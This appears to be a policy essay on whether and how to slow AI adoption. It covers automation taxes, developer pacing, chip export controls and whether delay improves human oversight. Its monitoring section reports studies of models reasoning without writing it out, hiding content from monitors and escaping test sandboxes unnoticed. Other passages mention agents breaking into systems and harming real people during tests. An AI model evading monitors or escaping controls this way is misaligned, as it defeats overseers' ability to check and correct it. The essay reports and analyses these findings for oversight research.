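A universal basic income raises everyone's spending by a fixed amount. Firms earn more, but the savings and costs of replacing one more worker stay the same, so they automate just as much. A tax on profits doesn't reduce automation either, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

Giving workers shares helps a little, because some of the profit comes back as sales. Even if the ten firms gave their workers all their profits, automation would fall only from 66.5% to 63.6%. No firm would do this voluntarily, since each dollar it gave away would bring back about five cents in sales.

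Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can raise severance pay, but it leaves out the rival firms that lose sales. An agreement among all ten firms to stop automating at 35% would work if it held, but a firm that secretly automated 66.5% would increase its gain from $6.13 to about $11.09 per task, and its rivals couldn't easily detect this. Retraining can do more, because the problem would disappear if displaced workers recovered all their lost income. If they ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little.

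A tax works because it charges each firm for the sales that its rivals lose. With ten firms, the right charge is $31.50 for each automated task, which more than doubles the cost of using AI. The taxes now before Congress are far smaller, at 2% or 3%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and conclude that only a tax can solve the problem, but they don't include a compulsory cap. In their model, a cap of 35% would work equally well.

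The model covers a single period, so it shows how much firms automate rather than how fast. It supports a temporary limit only if displaced workers recover more of their income over time, which would lower the right tax.

### Does the lost demand disappear?

In the main version of the model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Relaxing this assumption changes the results less than one might expect. Ten firms automate 63.6% of their work if owners spend half their profits in the industry, and 100 firms automate 66.8% if owners spend 90%.

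But money that leaves one industry usually goes to another. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) makes this objection to a similar forecast of an AI-driven crisis by Citrini Research. Every dollar of output is income for somebody. Owners spend some of their share and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the harm, since layoffs reduce spending everywhere. That is true, but owners' spending and investment also reach other industries, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

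The model also measures money rather than goods. Its firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so when spending falls, prices fall, and part of what the firms lose is a gain for their remaining customers. The model leaves out any response by a central bank, which could counter a general fall in spending.

Models of whole economies give mixed results. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation lowers consumption if it badly hurts low-skilled workers, makes retraining harder, wears out existing equipment and benefits only a few owners. With higher productivity, less disruption and broader ownership, it raises consumption. He places the United States near the boundary between the two cases. In the model in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), wages adjust until everyone has a job, so automation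 changes which tasks people do but not how many people work.

Banerjee and Wang (*The Reverse Big Push*, 2026) also link layoffs to lost sales but find that a region can have two stable outcomes. Suppose a design studio that retains its staff pays $400,000 in wages and keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. A studio that automates pays $100,000 in wages but keeps only 60 cents, because it spends more on AI from outside the region.

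| | Sales per firm | Profit with a full staff | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other firms keep their staff | $1.2 million | $680,000 | $620,000 |
| Other firms automate | $0.8 million | $320,000 | $380,000 |

Each studio does best by doing what the others do, but they all earn more if they all keep their staff. Once they all do, none gains by automating, so a permanent tax is unnecessary. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, and that the payments stop once the teams are back. California has a similar scheme, in which carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The argument is weaker for the United States as a whole, because much of the money that a region loses to an AI company stays in the country.

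Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They accept that displacement has not yet been large enough for this test, and describe the problem as a potential one. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the possibility that automation makes a firm's former workers harder to re-employ, and finds that the corrective tax stays the same if all firms are alike.

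Firms would have a reason to break a pace limit even if demand never fell, since a firm that automated while its rivals complied could undercut them. Voluntary promises are therefore unlikely to hold in an industry with many competitors. A government has a better chance of enforcing the limit because it can inspect payrolls and purchases and fine firms that cheat.

### The race among AI developers

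By July 2026, leading AI companies were describing their own position in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported growing agreement that progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman said pacing more capable models was "in everyone's interest" and that his company had helped word the employees' letter on pacing. In June, Anthropic had become the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

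The companies' public statements suggest that they would join a common slowdown. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would keep racing even if it were certain that the others had slowed, so if the companies mean what they say, their position is more like that of Banerjee and Wang's design studios, and reliable inspections could be enough. But a company gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown that may never happen, and neither Altman's remarks nor Anthropic's call, as Axios reported them, committed the company to a particular reduction. A company can stop briefly without its rivals, as OpenAI did when it paused training after its agents broke into other companies' systems.

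A handful of developers should find it easier to agree than thousands of employers would. In September, state legislators called for a pacing framework that developers would negotiate together and third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Competition law is an obstacle, because rivals who agree to restrict what they produce risk prosecution unless a government approves the agreement. New developers and foreign companies could also stay outside the agreement.

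### How activity crosses borders

A firm can get round a national limit by buying AI from a foreign supplier, running an open-weight model on its own computers, or buying finished work from a foreign company that uses AI. Investors can also build their next office or data centre in another country.

Firms undermine a limit meant to protect jobs most when they buy finished work from abroad. Suppose a country imposes the $31.50 tax, which raises the cost of an automated task from $30 to $61.50. If a foreign company sells the same work for $35, domestic firms will buy it from that company instead. The workers still lose their jobs, and the government collects no tax.

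Irwin and colleagues propose taxing AI where customers use it, which would cover purchases from foreign AI suppliers. This also answers an objection reported in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, that a tax on domestic AI providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones. But the tax would miss work done with AI abroad and then imported, and it would give firms a reason to develop their own models. To address the second problem, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* suggests adding a tax on data centres, though this would not reach data centres abroad.

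Governments may also lack the legal right to tax foreign suppliers. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an IMF working paper (Hebous, Crowley et al., 2026), identifies gaps in countries' rights to tax some income from highly digital businesses. It would be simpler to extend value-added tax to more digital services, an option Bloomberg Government describes. But most businesses can reclaim value-added tax on what they buy, so the tax would rarely discourage them from replacing staff with AI.

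### Border charges and agreements

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest border charges like those on carbon. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Policy Design Issues for Border Carbon Adjustments* (2026), carbon border charges aim to make foreign and domestic producers pay the same price for their emissions. The European Union began charging importers on 1 January 2026. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, notes that foreign producers can deduct carbon prices they have already paid at home, which encourages other governments to price carbon too.

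Politics soon interfered with the EU's carbon tariff. Kaufman (2026) reported in *Will the EU water down its new carbon tariff?* that the European Commission had proposed allowing exemptions. The United States warned that European climate rules could threaten a trade deal. Officials were also slow to decide how to count carbon prices paid abroad.

A border charge on automated work would be much harder to calculate than one on a steelworks' emissions, which an inspector can measure. No inspector can measure how many accountants a foreign supplier would have employed without AI, and a new company has no earlier staff to compare with. A flat charge on all imported accounting would avoid the calculation, but it would also penalise foreign firms that still employ accountants.

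An agreement among a few large economies would reduce the need for border charges. The United States, China and the European Union produce roughly 60% of the world's output, so few AI companies could ignore a common rule. They would find it hard to agree on one because their interests differ. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* distinguishes countries that own AI companies from countries that pay them fees. A common tax on AI use would raise money for the countries that pay fees, partly at the expense of American companies. The history of textile quotas suggests that work would also move to countries outside the agreement.

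### The chip rule of November 2026

Advanced chips are easier to control than AI services because they are physical objects and few companies make them. In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to computing power that customers rent abroad. BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

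Under the US rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

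Several details are designed to prevent evasion:

- Data centres that work together as one system count as one.
- A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.
- A licence is needed if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.
- Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, because of the risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American parents can be exempt.

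The United States added these controls after finding gaps in earlier ones. Quartz (May 2026) described concerns that Chinese companies had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with guidance that whether a licence is required depends on where the parent company is based.

The November rule is too new to judge by its results, but it shows that a government can regulate foreign data centres through the chips they need. The data centres must know who their customers are and how much computing power those customers use. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China went further in some respects. Baker McKenzie says it required testing by an independent American laboratory, and Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says it required a list of intended remote users from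 certain countries.

None of this shows what customers use the computing power for, and the threshold is far too high to limit job displacement. If each of the 760 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second and a clerk's work took a million tokens a day, the chips could do the work of about 66,000 clerks. The November rule also removed the export category for AI model weights, so it does little to stop anyone from copying a model and running it on chips they already own.

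### What inspectors could check

Governments can verify some parts of AI's economic use with records that they already collect.

| What the limit covers | Available evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip deliveries, electricity use, data-centre logs | Smaller runs and more efficient methods |
| Sales of AI services | Invoices and payments | Open-weight models on a firm's own computers |
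| Number of staff | Payroll and tax records | The reason for job losses, and work moved abroad |
| Imported services | Invoices | How much of the work AI did |

Inside one country, staff numbers are the easiest thing to check, because a firm can't easily hide from the tax office that it has stopped paying 50 clerks. It can hide an open-weight model on its own server, so using such models to evade a tax on tokens is easier than using them to evade a limit on job cuts.

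Between countries, however, a limit on training would be easier to verify than a limit on economic use. A leading developer may train a model on tens of thousands of chips in a few buildings, which foreign inspectors could visit. Economic use is spread across millions of employers, and few governments would let foreigners inspect their firms' payrolls. A treaty limiting how fast AI displaces workers would have to rely on each country's own statistics, which its government could adjust or delay.

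Inspecting training is not easy either, because inspectors would still have to tell it apart from work for customers, and a more efficient training run might need too few chips to attract attention.

### Slowing down alone

Axios reported that many American developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. The United States would give up income and could lose some of its influence over safety. A government can inspect and set rules for developers on its own territory, but those rules matter less if the most capable systems are built elsewhere.

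This is a stronger objection to limiting capability than to limiting adoption. The United States could slow the replacement of workers at home while its developers continued to train new models and sell them abroad. Those developers would still lose some revenue. If a developer earned half its revenue at home and the limit reduced that half by a fifth, it would have 10% less revenue to spend on research, including safety research.

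Some limits also benefit the country that adopts them whatever other countries do. If employers in Ohio lay off fewer people at once, Ohio's retraining programmes are less crowded, however fast employers in Shanghai automate. Limits on hospitals and city governments work the same way, because their work mostly can't move abroad. Call centres and software companies have foreign competitors, so limiting them could speed up job losses.

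Countries that import AI have a further reason to act alone, because taxing its use lets them keep some of the money that would otherwise go to foreign owners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* assumes that the income from owning AI is about an eighth of national output. However, the owners' home country might retaliate, and no limit on a country's own use of AI would protect it from a dangerous system developed elsewhere.

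## Whether slower change improves human oversight

A country that managed to enforce a pace limit would gain time. This delay would improve human oversight only if, when AI use reached a given level, people could check and correct a larger share of it than they could have at that level on a faster path.

Let $W$ be the amount of AI work that needs checking and $C$ the amount that people can check properly, both equal to 1 at the start. AI work grows at rate $g$ a year. Checking capacity grows at rate $r$ a year as time passes, because universities train inspectors and legislatures pass laws. It also grows by $b$% for every 1% growth in AI work, because people learn on the job. AI work takes $\ln W/g$ years to reach a given level, so the share that people can check at that point is

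$$\frac{C}{W} = W^{\,b + r/g - 1}$$

Slowing AI down raises this share only by increasing $r/g$. If checking capacity grows only through use, $r$ is zero, so the speed doesn't affect the share.

| How checking capacity grows | Share checked after tenfold growth, AI work doubling every year | The same, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year with time | 18% | 34% |
| 41% a year with time | 32% | 100% |
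| Only through use ($b=0.5$) | 32% | 32% |
| 20% a year, but half that rate if AI slows down | 18% | 18% |

When oversight capacity grows only through use, a slowdown can increase the share of AI work that people are able to check, but only because there is less work to check. After three years, people could check 59% of it on the slow path and 35% on the fast one. The last row covers the case where governments and companies respond to slower change by putting less effort into oversight.

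### What people could do with more time

Laws take time to write, however fast a technology spreads. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people can't foresee a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then they find it hard to change. A pace limit can give lawmakers more time between the first clear evidence of a problem and the point when everyone depends on the technology.

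Suppose a harm becomes visible three years after AI reaches 10% of its eventual adoption, and legislators need another two years to respond. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, adoption would be at 94% of its eventual level when the law took effect. On his slow path, it would be at 33%, and most firms could still design their procedures around the law.

The advantage shrinks if the harm appears only once adoption reaches 50%, as in models where people learn about harm through use. A response two years later would come at 88% adoption on the fast path and 65% on the slow one, so delay would still help somewhat, though it would not reveal the problem any earlier.

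Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability can also give people time to build defences. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic restricted access to the model, which gave software makers a chance to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's Sam Altman has since argued for pacing AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

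The benefit of that interval depends on how quickly people use it. If administrators repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every three months, a one-year delay reduces the number of easy targets by 94%. Hospitals and water companies that never install the repairs are as exposed after the year as before it.

### Code review at one company

The best evidence on how a rapid rise in output affects human checking comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The paper estimates that AI's contribution was between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling.

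Human review did not keep up. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The following figures, calculated from He and colleagues' percentages, show what happened for every 100 changes that developers had submitted in early 2025:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
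| Human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on two thirds more changes than before, so people were doing more checking in total. But the number of changes that no human had reviewed increased ninefold. Automated reviewers checked many of those changes, and their coverage rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

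The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes than before. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that lighter review was just as good. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and even then they may fix the code instead. A security flaw like those Mythos found could stay in the code for years without affecting the figures.

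The reviewers had too much to review, and don't seem to have neglected AI's work in particular. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

If the number of changes had grown only 1.5-fold, the same reviewers could have kept their old workload. But the company may have found more reviewers because there was more to review, in which case slower growth would have left it with fewer. One company's history isn't enough to show which would have happened.

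Open-source AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations, using code review as a rough measure of human attention. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI involvement, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. Among the most heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

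### Monitoring AI agents

Companies increasingly use one AI system to monitor another, which could let the capacity to check AI work grow as fast as the work itself. This depends on monitorability, which the UK government's AI Security Institute defines in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

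In May 2026, AISI published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, warning that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened (summarised in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that this was happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

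One such property is that models have usually had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which a monitor can then read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that, without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

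AISI also had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. The monitor could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, but the model still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The report concludes that monitoring is still useful but shows no sign of improving without further effort.

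The properties that AISI measured depend on what the models can do, not on how many businesses use them. Halving the number of firms that adopt AI would not make each system easier to monitor. Slower growth in capability might help, because researchers would have more time to develop monitors for each generation of models. A limit on adoption could still reduce the damage if monitoring failed, since fewer hospitals and banks would depend on the systems.

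### Capability inside the companies

Slowing adoption while capability keeps growing creates an overhang, a widening gap between possible and actual use. If the amount of work AI systems could do doubled each year but a limit held growth in actual use to 25% a year, the ratio of possible to actual use would grow more than sixfold in four years. If the limit then ended suddenly, a regulator that had prepared to check only the permitted level of use could be overwhelmed by how much more firms could start using.

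Some of this gap already exists inside AI companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies.

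Keeping a model inside a company makes it easier to oversee, because the company can record everything the model does, restrict its access and switch it off. None of this is possible once thousands of people have downloaded a copy. But it also leaves the strongest systems with a few firms, where legislators, customers and outside researchers can't easily examine them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

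AI developers also use their own models heavily. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. A limit on replacing clerks or drivers would not affect this use, even though it is the one most likely to speed up advances in AI capability.

Slower adoption could also weaken oversight by reducing the number of visible failures, since people often improve their controls only after something goes wrong. But the most instructive failures of 2026 occurred during tests rather than ordinary commercial use. Small trials can therefore replace some of the lost experience, though they would miss failures that appear only at scale. A legal duty to report serious incidents would let others learn from them.

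### Losing influence slowly

People might also lose control without any AI system escaping or disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI provided most of the revenue and did most of the work, that reason would weaken even if elections continued.

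The argument doesn't require fast progress. A company might replace a few managers with AI each year for 30 years because each replacement saved money, and end up with nobody who understood its decisions. A slow transition could even make this loss of understanding harder to notice. Something similar has begun on a small scale at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where a growing share of the code has never been read by a person. Managers there could still reverse this.

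Kulveit and colleagues recommend carefully moderating the growth of AI's influence, but they also want new ways to strengthen people's influence, international coordination and extensive regulation. Slower change would give people longer to build these protections, and voters might act in time if they saw a neighbouring country lose control of its institutions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose influence, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted during that loss. A lasting limit on AI capability would undermine that assumption, but only postponing the same amount of automation would not.

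If the danger comes from how much people eventually hand over to AI, permanently keeping AI out of particular roles helps more than temporarily limiting the speed of change. Reserving judicial and legislative decisions for people would preserve some human influence even if everything else changed quickly.

### The argument for going faster

The strongest theoretical challenge to slowing down comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which argues that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster by shortening a dangerous period.

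Let $A$ be the level of technology, $\dot A$ the speed at which it advances and $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk at each level. The cumulative risk is

$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

and the probability of survival is $e^{-X}$. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves $X$. If the world faces a 1% risk each year until it reaches a safe level of technology, a journey of 50 years carries a total risk of about 39%, while one of 25 years carries about 22%. Stopping halfway would be worst of all, because the yearly risk would continue forever and disaster would eventually be certain.

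Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why risk might fall as technology advances. As in Jones's model, people become less willing to take risks as they get richer, so they spend more on safety. Risk could therefore rise at first and then fall, like pollution in some industrialising countries. In their numerical example, the probability of survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. In a December 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

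The argument depends on several conditions, all of which are doubtful for AI:

- **The danger must eventually pass.** If advanced technology never becomes safe, disaster is certain at any speed. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people often assume the danger is temporary without giving much reason.
- **Safety must speed up too.** Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only with calendar time, and faster technology then reduces the chance of survival to zero. This resembles the case for delay, in which institutions and monitoring methods need years to develop.
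- **Risk must come mainly from having a technology, rather than from introducing it.** If doubling the pace of new releases doubles the yearly risk, speed makes no difference, because the danger lasts half as long. If it more than doubles the risk, going slower is safer. This could happen if inspectors had to examine two new systems at once and did both jobs badly.
- **Governments must respond reasonably well.** Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the spending on safety. They add that people might underestimate the risk if an AI's values became fixed before anyone realised how dangerous it was.

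Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge most of these limits, and say they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. Their argument is strongest against a general slowdown that also delays vaccines, safety research and wealth, and much weaker against restrictions on particular uses of AI.

Gan combines the two sides of the argument for frontier AI development. In his model, slowing down prolongs the danger from existing systems, but safety research during the extra time makes later systems less dangerous. He starts from a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. Applying his formula to a 12-month pause at the start, with different amounts of safety research, gives these results:

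| What happens | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Pause with no progress on safety | 76% |
| Pause with all computing power serving customers | 57% |
| Pause with safety research at its usual rate | 40% |
| Pause with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety | 15% |

The absolute figures are only as reliable as the forecasters' judgments behind Gan's model, so the differences between the rows are more informative. A pause without any safety progress slightly increases the risk, but the same pause can be very valuable if developers move their computing power to safety research. Pausing early adds little risk in this model because the first systems are much less dangerous than later ones.

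### What governments have done with the time so far

Governments have already had some time to prepare, because firms have been slow to adopt AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Britain used part of that time to build new capacity. In November 2023 it opened what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has since tested many leading models before release. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40-fold. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. The institute reported the decline in monitorability a year later, so one kind of protection can improve while another gets worse.

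Legislators wrote new rules but often put off the most demanding ones. The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its first obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024, but in August 2025 legislators postponed its start by five months. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later.

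American support for displaced workers shrank over the same period, as Congress failed to renew or replace Trade Adjustment Assistance. This record gives little reason to expect governments to use extra time well without further measures. They would be more likely to do so if a pace limit came with money for inspectors and deadlines for finishing the standards.

AISI's pause in some of its cybersecurity testing is a small example of people making use of a delay. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and said it would make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had made the changes by 1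 October and could resume most of its testing.

The pause had a purpose, conditions for ending it and an organisation responsible for meeting them. But it applied only to AISI's testing, so AI developers could keep improving their models while AISI ran fewer tests. A pause like this can improve the quality of oversight while temporarily reducing the amount.

### Signs that a delay is working

A regulator could check whether a delay is improving oversight by measuring a few things before the delay starts and again about every six months.

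| What to measure | Sign of progress | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of human review | The share of AI work that gets written comments holds steady as output grows | Approvals without comment replace them |
| Detection | People and monitors catch more planted errors and staged escapes | The catch rate falls with each new model |
| Speed of correction | The time from first report to repair gets shorter | Known problems accumulate |
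| Ability to stop | Hospitals and banks can work safely for a day without AI | Staff no longer know how |
| Access to internal models | Outside testers examine the strongest models before companies rely on them | The gap between internal and public models grows unexamined |
| New rules | Regulators finish standards on time | They postpone the deadlines |

The planted errors give the most direct evidence, but small samples would be misleading. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the regulator would need about 290 planted errors in each round, and their difficulty would have to stay the same from round to round. She should also use the newest models for the staged escapes, because a monitor that catches last year's model every time may miss this year's.

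She would also need to know what would have happened without the limit. One way to find out is to introduce the limit in some regions or hospitals a year before others, then compare the two groups when each reaches the same level of AI use. A comparison on the same date would favour the slower group because it had less AI to oversee. If the two groups catch the same share of errors at the same level of use, the delay has not improved oversight, and extending it would need a different justification.
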